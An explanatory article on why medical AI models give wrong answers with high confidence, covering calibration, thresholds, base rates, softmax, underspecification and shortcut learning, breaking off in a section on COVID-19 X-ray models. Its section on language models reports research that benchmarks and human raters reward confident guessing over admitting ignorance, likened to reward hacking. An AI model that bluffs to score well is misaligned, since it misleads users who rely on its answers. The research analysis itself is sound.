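# Confident errors of pattern-finding AI in medicine, and how people check for them

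## What a pattern-finding model reports, and what counts as a confident error

Machine-learning models in medicine take an input, such as an X-ray, a patient record or the structure of a molecule, and return a number. Screening programmes use them to pick out people who may have tuberculosis, surgeons can use them to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and drug researchers use them to rank the compounds in chemical libraries too large to test in full. Most of these systems are pattern-finding models, which developers fit to past examples and which contain no description of how a disease or a drug works. The number such a model gives with an answer is its score. Scores are right often enough to be useful, but some are badly wrong, and a wrong answer can have a high score with nothing on the screen to indicate the error.

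### Fitting a model to examples

Fitting a model starts with labelled examples, which are past inputs for which someone has already established the answer. The label for a chest X-ray may come from a laboratory test of the patient's sputum, and the label for a molecule from whether bacteria grew in a dish. The model begins as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest model that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes is logistic regression, which computes a probability score from a weighted combination of the input variables. A deep neural network instead passes the input through many layers of nonlinear computation. The usual fitting procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts to lower the average error on the examples. A penalty term discourages the model from fitting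 the quirks of those examples too closely. Developers also hold back some labelled cases to test the finished model on inputs that were not used for fitting.

Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *A machine learning model trained on a high-throughput antibacterial screen*. Their laboratory had earlier tested 29,537 compounds against *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium that infects people with weakened immunity. They labelled as active the 256 compounds (0.87%) that had inhibited growth beyond a set cutoff. They fitted a neural network to 80% of the data and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The network could then score any molecule from 0 to 1, including molecules the laboratory had never tested.

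A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, and some developers intend it as one. If the scores are calibrated, about nine in ten cases scored 0.9 will have the predicted outcome. Checking this requires comparing the scores with observed outcomes.

### Thresholds, and how to count the mistakes

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold and treat scores at or above it as a yes and lower scores as a no. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice is medical rather than statistical, because it sets how many needless interventions a clinic will accept for each useful one. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each patient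 with a malignant tumour who gets the advanced surgery she needs. Clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Van Calster and colleagues tried ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold 578 women came out positive, 414 of them correctly. Another 316 came out negative, and 20 of those had cancer after all. The usual measures follow from these counts:

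- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who come out positive: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who come out negative: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive outputs that are true positives: 414 of 578, or 72%.

Positive predictive value, the proportion of a model's positive results that are correct, comes closest to what a clinician needs to know at the bedside. Sensitivity and specificity are less direct because they measure how often the model is right given the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not yet know.

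The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so none with cancer would get the advanced operation.

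### One X-ray and one molecule

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied a tuberculosis screening programme in Uganda that used X-ray software to select people for further testing. Participants were X-rayed with a portable machine in a tent near a clinic or a market. A program named qXR scored each image from 0 to 1 on the spot, using no other information about the person. If the score passed the threshold, staff asked for sputum and sent it for Xpert, a laboratory test for the tuberculosis bacterium.

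People can step in at several points on this path. Whoever takes the X-ray can repeat a poor image, and a clinician can look at the image as well as the score. The sputum test comes after the score and before any treatment. The programme's managers set the threshold. In Uganda, the researchers started with the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5 and lowered it to 0.1 within five months. They estimated that the lower setting raises sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% and cuts specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) treats this trade-off as a decision for each programme, because a low threshold finds more cases only if the local laboratory can handle the extra samples.

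A molecule goes through more steps after the model's prediction, and an error at each step mostly costs money. Rahman and colleagues ran their fitted network over a virtual library of 224,205 natural products, ranked them by score, and removed those with known antimicrobial activity or toxicity. Of the 100 top-ranked compounds, they tested 43 that were for sale. Five inhibited *B. cenocepacia*, and one of these, STL558147, also inhibited all five of the other bacterial species they tried it on. The researchers checked by spectroscopy that the supplier had sent the right substance, then looked for the bacterial protein it acts on.

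In this kind of work, which chemists call virtual screening, researchers often use their testing budget instead of a score threshold to decide which molecules count as positive. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (2025), for example, counts the 100 top-ranked molecules as positive, whatever their scores, because a laboratory might realistically test that many. The share of them that prove active is called the hit rate, and is the same as positive predictive value. People can intervene by filtering the ranked list, choosing what to buy and designing the laboratory test. Rahman and colleagues had a hit rate of 12% among the natural products and 26% among already approved drugs, which they present as at least a 14-fold gain over the 0.87% of their original screen. This somewhat overstates the model's benefit, because they used a more permissive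 definition of activity in the follow-up tests.

### Why most positives can be false

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so a model with good sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags if the condition is rare. Two invented examples show the arithmetic.

| | Patients | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
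| Truly ill or active | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| True positives | 90 | 900 |
| False positives | 990 | 9,990 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Among the patients, 9,900 are healthy, and a tenth of them test positive, so there are 990 false positives compared with 90 real cases. The molecule model makes false alarms at a tenth of that rate, but active molecules are also ten times rarer, so a similar share of its positives are false. If the same patient model were used in a ward where 10% of people have the disease, half of its positives would be right.

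Real figures are similar. In Uganda, 7,219 people had a valid sputum result after their score passed the threshold in use at the time, and 382 of them (5.3%) tested positive. The estimated AUC was 0.92. *AI-driven virtual screening platform identifies novel NSUN2 inhibitor candidates* (2026), a search for cancer drugs, reports an AUC of 0.85 on 200,000 held-out compounds, but 96.6% of the compounds the model predicted to be active were false positives.

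The right base rate is harder to determine for molecules than for patients. *Pre-trained molecular representations enable antimicrobial discovery* (2025) gives a typical yield of 1 to 3% for an antibiotic library screen, whereas the NSUN2 paper puts true actives below 0.01% of chemical space. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, a 1% base rate would give a positive predictive value of about 48%, and a 0.01% base rate would give less than 1%.

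Researchers can avoid the worst of this problem by taking only the highest-ranked candidates. In *Transfer learning enables discovery of sub-micromolar antibacterials for ESKAPE pathogens*, García-Ortegón, Seal and colleagues (2025) used a training set of 81,225 compounds, of which only 159 were active. They screened more than a billion molecules by computer, chose 156 high-ranking and chemically varied ones, and found that 54% were active against *E. coli* in the laboratory. Such a strict cutoff lowers sensitivity, because it must miss nearly all the active molecules in the library. A drug company can accept that, but a tuberculosis screening programme can't, because it would miss most of the people who have the disease.

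### The confident error

A confident error is a wrong output that comes with a high score or assured wording and gives the user no warning. "High" here means high confidence in the answer given, so a tuberculosis score of 0.02 is a firm no. If the person has tuberculosis, that score is as much a confident error as a false alarm at 0.98. It is also harder to discover, because nobody follows it up. Of the 52,835 people screened in Uganda, 43,886 scored below 0.1, and once the programme had settled on 0.1 as its threshold, it did not ask people who scored below it for sputum. Sung and colleagues therefore had to assume what share of the low scorers would have tested positive. Their main assumption of 0.1% gives about 44 people. At 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, the number is about 130, and the estimated sensitivity at the 0.1 threshold drops from 89.9% to 74.5%.

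Other errors come with a warning sign, such as an estimate close to a diagnostic threshold. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) uses distance from the threshold to distinguish these errors from confident ones. It studies models that estimate the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that its main pumping chamber expels at each beat, from an ultrasound and an electrocardiogram (ECG). An ejection fraction of 40% or less points to a form of heart failure. If the ultrasound is missing and the estimate falls just on the wrong side of 40%, the researchers call the failure loud, because a borderline figure invites a second reading; if it falls far on the wrong side, they call it silent. In simulated data, just under a third of such failures were silent, whichever input was removed. The researchers designed the structure of those data themselves, so the fraction doesn't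 measure how often silent failures occur in real patients. They also caution that distance from a threshold is only a proxy for whether a monitor could catch the error.

A model could warn the doctor more directly. MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* (2026) describes a proposed design in which the system checks whether its confidence matches the available evidence and, if not, requests a specific test or a specialist's opinion. Its answer might still be wrong, but the request would give the doctor a reason to check it.

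A score can also rank patients correctly and still mislead a reader who takes it for a probability. Sung and colleagues state that qXR scores are "not directly interpretable as probabilities". In their results, sputum tests were positive for 0.8% of people with scores between 0.1 and 0.2, 2.5% of those between 0.4 and 0.59, and 23.7% of those at 0.9 or higher. A reader who took a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of tuberculosis would greatly overestimate the risk. The mistake is easy to make. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026), on a clinic in Mozambique, describes the score of a later version of the software as the probability of "TB-associated abnormalities". Even by that description, the score is about how the lung looks, and other diseases can look similar.

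Whether a high score is misread or is a confident error depends on what people use it for. Of the 1,148 people in Uganda with scores of 0.9 or more and a sputum result, 876 tested negative. For each of these 876 people, a high score used as a reason to collect sputum led to a laboratory test, but it would have been a confident error if used as a diagnosis.

Summary figures can hide the fact that confident errors are concentrated in certain cases. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) sorted chest X-rays by how much a model's output changed when the image was altered. In the quarter of X-rays where the output changed most, sensitivity was lower by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the AUC and the model's confidence were both high.

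### Patterns without causes

People who say that a model "only detects patterns" mean that it records which features went together with which labels. Toma and Yusupov write that the parameters hold population-wide statistical associations, with no mechanistic understanding of disease. In the Ugandan data, older participants were almost three times as likely as younger ones to have an abnormal X-ray, though tuberculosis was about equally common in both groups. Sung and colleagues suspect that other lung conditions, including old, undiagnosed tuberculosis, explain the difference. The same score can therefore mean a different risk for different people: a 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to a score of 0.47 in men under 40 and 0.89 in women of 40 and over. The software reads only the image, so it does not adjust for age or sex.

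An association can still be useful if it holds among the cases at hand and someone checks the result. STL558147 resembles rifampicin, an established antibiotic, and a model fitted to molecular structures can detect that kind of resemblance without any account of how rifampicin kills bacteria. Rahman and colleagues later reduced the bacterium's production of the protein that rifampicin attacks. This made the bacterium more vulnerable to STL558147 as well as to rifampicin, and they concluded that the two compounds probably share a target. Dajiang Liu, who directs artificial intelligence and biomedical informatics at Penn State College of Medicine, says similarly in an interview by Schley (2026), in *Q&A*, that the models narrow the search but their predictions still need experimental and clinical validation.

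Associations can also stop holding over time or fail to hold in other settings. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Toma and Yusupov give the example of children's wrists, which contain growth plates, where the bone is still developing. Models fitted to X-rays from patients of mixed ages can lose nearly all their specificity on children, presumably because a growth plate can look like a break. With molecules, the shift is often in the ratio of active to inactive ones. *TRPM8 virtual screening* (2026), a search for compounds that act on a cold-sensing protein, started from a training set with about three active molecules for every inactive one. The test sets had 48 and 706 inactive molecules for every active one, and the paper links false positives to that mismatch. Adding 75,595 presumably inactive molecules to the training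 set sharply reduced the false positives.

After a shift in the data, a model may still rank patients well by risk but give inaccurate probabilities. Developers fitted ADNEX to patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. When Van Calster and colleagues tested it on women recruited from 2015 to 2019, the AUC was still 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Only external validation, a test on patients from another place or period, reveals such a gap.

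### The order of the checks

Before acting on a score, it helps to understand how a wrong answer can get a high one. For a diagnosis, the checks then begin with the pattern the model uses, because a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease) undermines the later checks. The next steps are calibrating the scores and choosing which cases a person must read. Diagnoses that a language model writes out in words need their own checks, since they may come with no score. The hospital then tests the system on its own patients, before and during use, and arranges how clinicians will check individual outputs. For a drug candidate, chemists examine the prediction before anyone makes the molecule, and then laboratory tests and trials in people establish whether the molecule works.

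## Why a wrong answer can carry a high score

A wrong answer can get a high score because of the formula that produces the score, the way developers train the model, or gaps in the training data. The way developers grade language models creates a further problem for those models.

### A formula that always names a winner

A network that sorts inputs into classes first computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits into scores:

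score of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The highest score is the model's confidence in its answer.

Suppose a chest X-ray model with three classes, tuberculosis, pneumonia and normal, is given an X-ray of a knee. If the logits are −3, −5 and −6, the scores are 84%, 11% and 4%. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 would give the same scores, because only the differences between logits matter. The division therefore removes any sign from the low logits that the image fits none of the classes. The model can't give a score to "none of these" unless the developers add a class for it. With two classes, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the difference between the two logits.

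For inputs that belong to one of the classes, softmax is a reasonable choice. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call it the correct way to turn logits into estimated probabilities when training uses the standard loss. They also tested one of their networks, which sorted small colour photographs into ten categories, on other kinds of input. Its average confidence was 0.95 on test photographs of the kind it had learned from, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on blurred random noise. Scores spread evenly over the ten classes would have been 0.1 each. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the test photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

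### Training that rewards ever-larger margins

Developers usually fit classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, which for each training example is minus the logarithm of the score the network gives to the correct class. In a two-class model, if the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other, the score is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling every logit changes none of the answers, but it raises the score to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.018. Doubling them again gives a score of 0.9997 and a loss of 0.0003. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, but it never reaches zero.

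Wrong answers in training normally keep the margins from growing too large. If 88 of 100 similar training cases are positive, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 2, which gives the correct score of 0.88. But a large network can fit the quirks of its examples closely enough to get all 100 right, and then the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Among new patients who look like these, 88 in 100 may still be positive, but the network gives them scores close to 1.

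*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. During one stretch of the large network's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the test images got worse, so a developer who kept the version with the fewest errors would have kept the worse probabilities. The researchers saw more overconfidence in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large parameters, although they say they cannot claim that these factors caused it. On most of their datasets, a simple rescaling of the logits called temperature scaling corrected the scores surprisingly well.

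Those networks are now old, and larger networks are not always overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a far larger network of a later design. GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training on text, which also used cross-entropy. They were less well calibrated after OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning.

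Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect good calibration from the initial training. If raising or lowering the model's high probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss, training hasn't yet reached a minimum. This is compatible with the 2017 results because the argument concerns the data the model is trained on. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly can be almost certain about them and still be well calibrated on them. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy on new images, where it makes more mistakes. A hospital therefore can't tell from a network's size or design whether its scores are too high, and has to compare them with outcomes.

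### More certainty further from the data

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate. If someone keeps scaling up an input, it eventually enters a last region that extends to infinity. There, the margin between the top class and the others grows in proportion to the distance the input moves. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence then approaches 1 for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way within a region.

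In a two-class model whose margin is 2t at distance t from the training data, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2t)), which is 0.88 at t = 1, 0.98 at t = 2 and 0.99995 at t = 5. Read as a probability, the last figure implies about one error in 22,000, even though the model may have had no examples in that region. Temperature scaling doesn't help much, since halving all the margins only means that confidence reaches 0.99995 at t = 10 instead.

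The proof doesn't directly cover images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested images experimentally by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 to 28 across their four networks. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and in each network at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. The researchers had pushed these images towards high confidence, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary bad scans. Numbers in a patient record have no fixed maximum. A body weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large, and the model will still return a score for it unless the software rejects it.

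This behaviour depends on the type of network. In networks whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples, confidence spreads evenly over the classes when an input is far from those examples. The researchers also reduced the problem in ReLU networks by adding noise images to the training and penalising confident answers on them. The photograph classifier's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on similar photographs from other categories it stayed at 0.76. An X-ray from an unfamiliar machine looks much more like a normal X-ray than like noise, so this remedy probably helps least with the unfamiliar inputs a hospital is most likely to receive.

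### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Statisticians distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines both in a review of 53 papers, mostly on recordings of the heart, brain and muscles. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even if developers could fit the best possible model to unlimited examples. A disconnected ECG lead causes it, because the recording no longer contains the information the model needs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, either because the training set has too few examples of some kind or because of a distribution shift, such as a change of patients or equipment.

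*Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) gives skin-lesion classifiers as an example of missing knowledge. Developers have often trained them largely on data from light-skinned people, and the classifiers do worse on darker skin and on rare lesions. More training examples would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not help with a disconnected lead.

In principle, these two problems call for different responses. If the recording is too noisy, a second reader of it can't do better, and the patient needs a new recording or a different test. If the model hasn't learned what it needs to read the recording, a clinician with that knowledge may still read it correctly.

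A clinician can't tell from a single score how much evidence supports it. Imagine two patients who both get a score of 0.7. The training data included a thousand patients like the first, of whom 700 had the disease, so the first patient's score is a well-founded estimate. The data included nobody like the second. Ten networks that fit the training data equally well would give the second patient scores anywhere from 0.2 to 0.99, and the hospital happens to own one that gives 0.7, so this score is an accident of training. The two scores can match because softmax shows only how the total is divided between the classes, not how much evidence is behind that division.

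De Jong and colleagues conclude that no existing method can yet reliably estimate the two uncertainties separately when a model sorts cases into classes. The two estimates tend to rise and fall together, and when the data are very noisy, current methods also fail to detect missing knowledge. The reviewers therefore consider it infeasible, for now, to use these estimates to choose between a new recording and a second reader.

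The same distinction applies to drug candidates. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty to noise and ambiguity in the laboratory measurements used as labels. Missing knowledge is a particular concern in drug discovery because chemists want predictions for molecules that differ from those already tested. According to the survey, this problem is especially acute for models first trained on huge collections of unlabelled molecules and then adapted with few labelled ones, since laboratories use these models where measurements are scarce.

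### Equal test results, different answers

The problem with the ten networks in the example above also occurs in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Similarly, a set of equations with more unknowns than equations has many solutions. Developers normally choose a model by its test results. If several models have the same results, details such as the random starting values of the parameters determine which one a hospital gets.

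The researchers tried this with a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. They trained it ten times with the same data and settings, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They tested all ten versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on these photographs than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested this didn't explain the difference (p = 0.007).

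They also compared the calibration of two of the versions, or how their scores related to observed disease. This relationship was nearly identical in both versions for the four familiar camera types, but markedly different for the new camera. A clinic that checked its version only on familiar cameras could not have predicted how far to trust its scores on the new one.

A similar experiment with ten versions of a skin-condition classifier gave weaker evidence. For one of the darker skin types, accuracy varied more between versions than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the variation for other types was consistent with chance. The researchers call these results exploratory.

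D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of identically trained classifiers on ordinary photographs. The two classifiers in a pair gave different answers for 24.5% of standard test photographs, and for 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object that other researchers had collected differently. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so on average at least about a quarter of the answers on the second set must have been wrong. Pairs of a larger model with much more initial training data disagreed less often, but they still disagreed on 9.4% of the first set and 25.3% of the second.

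When a training set rewards a shortcut, the shortcut improves the test results, so retraining with the same data would tend to reproduce the fault. With underspecification, by contrast, a model that relies on real signs of disease may score just as well on the test as one that doesn't, so the developer can't tell from the test which is better. Developers may therefore be able to steer training towards the better model without losing accuracy. But a good test result for one version is weak evidence of how another version will behave in a new clinic, even if the supplier has changed only the random starting values.

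### Why language models guess

A language model's errors are often plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for one researcher's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute hallucinations partly to the initial training on text and partly to what developers do afterwards.

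In the initial training, the model learns to assign probabilities to pieces of text. It can therefore also serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid, if one counts every statement above a certain probability as valid. The researchers consider a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and prove that

rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − (miscalibration)

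The last two terms are small when the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones and the model is well calibrated. So if the judge can't tell true from false, the model must produce falsehoods, even when every sentence in its training text is true.

Birthdays illustrate this, because no pattern connects a person's name with a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. The proof's estimate for such facts uses a method of Alan Turing's. He took the share of items that appear only once in a sample as an estimate of how much of the whole the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same may be true of details that appear in only one medical case report, although the researchers did not study medical text.

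None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would fail at the task of the initial training, which is to match the statistics of ordinary text. Even a well-calibrated model can mislead its readers. If it gives every date a probability of 1 in 365, it still writes a single date, and the reader doesn't see the probability.

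Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading.

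One proposal is for benchmarks to announce a confidence threshold t, then give one point for a right answer, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and give zero for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess that is 60% likely to be right would then lose 3 points on average, whereas it would earn 0.6 if only accuracy were graded.

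The argument shows what a model would do if its training maximised these benchmark scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in actual products comes from that incentive. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that current evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version published in *Nature*, keeps both parts of the argument.

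The *Nature* publication did not settle how much each cause contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but does not separate them by experiment. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, so differences in its behaviour can reveal the effect of the incentive.

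Better benchmarks might leave another incentive in place. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during later training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. If so, a model could do well on a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers and still sound too sure in conversation. *I-CALM* (2026) states the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt of an already trained model, which doesn't require the benchmarks to change. Giving the model a search tool also reduces hallucinations, but as Kalai and colleagues note, accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

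### How much a high score is worth

A high score is not itself a sign of error. On test images like those they had learned from, the networks of Hein and colleagues were only moderately overconfident. The ten-category photograph classifier averaged 95% confidence and was right 91% of the time. A digit classifier averaged 99% confidence and was right slightly more often than that. The worst of the four, which sorted photographs into a hundred categories, averaged 75% confidence and was right 68% of the time. Confidence also helped somewhat in telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, since it was lower on average for the house numbers than for the familiar photographs.

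A hypothetical clinic takes 1,000 retinal photographs, 980 with its usual camera and 20 with a new one. The model has a confidence of at least 0.95 on 900 of the photographs from the usual camera, and 27 of those answers are wrong. It reaches the same confidence on 10 of the photographs from the new camera, and 5 of those answers are wrong. In total, 878 of the 910 confident answers are right, or 96%. If the disease is rare, most of these will be correct negatives. A doctor who rejected every confident answer would do far worse than one who accepted them all. But a confident answer on a photograph from the new camera is as likely to be wrong as right, and its score looks the same as the other 900. To identify the answers from the new camera, the clinic needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as which camera took each photograph.

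## Finding out which pattern the model uses

A model may recognise which camera took a photograph. If sicker patients are usually photographed with one particular camera, the model can use that camera to predict disease. A model that relies on such a shortcut can do well on standard benchmarks and still fail in real use (Geirhos et al., 2020). In medicine, the shortcut may be a hospital's X-ray machine, a technician's marker or a treatment the patient has already had. The first check on a diagnostic model is whether its scores depend on signs of the disease or on something that merely accompanies it.

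### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

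*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule was true of the data but dangerous to act on. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than average. If hospitals had used the model to help decide whom to admit, they could have sent these patients home. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, the treatment) distorts the association between two others.

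The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't see what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer type of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 features for each patient. The model adds up separate contributions:

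log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for ten pairs of features

A doctor can view each contribution as a graph, and delete or redraw any that makes no medical sense. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the less readable random forests (0.846). The model too had learned the asthma pattern, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later AAAS conference presentation, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they say they believe the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing.

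A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so predicting a low risk for them made the model look more accurate.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

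A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both places combined. Scored on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It reached 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

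An invented example shows how a rule with no medical content can do so well. Two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and the rule labels everyone at hospital A ill and everyone at hospital B healthy.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 (30%) | 20 (2%) | 320 |
| Healthy | 700 | 980 | 1,680 |
| Ill patients called ill | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 0 | 980 | 980 |
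| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

The rule's overall sensitivity is 300 of 320, or 94%, and its specificity is 980 of 1,680, or 58%. The AUC is calculated by comparing every ill patient with every healthy one, which makes 537,600 pairs. In 294,000 of them, the ill patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 14,000 it ranks them the wrong way round. In the other 229,600, both patients are at the same hospital, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or 0.76. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the rule is no better than guessing.

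Suppose the rule gives everyone at hospital A a score of 0.30 and everyone at hospital B a score of 0.02. These scores are perfectly calibrated, overall and within each hospital, because they equal the true rates of disease. A calibration check would not reveal the shortcut, so people have to look for shortcuts first.

Zech and colleagues tested whether a difference in disease rates encourages a network to use which hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. They assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is clear evidence of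 a shortcut. The fall is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the two confidence intervals overlap.

Part of the original difference between the hospitals may also come from labelling. Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two sites.

### COVID-19 models trained on two sources

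Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH's collection of 112,120, so any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, matched the diagnosis perfectly.

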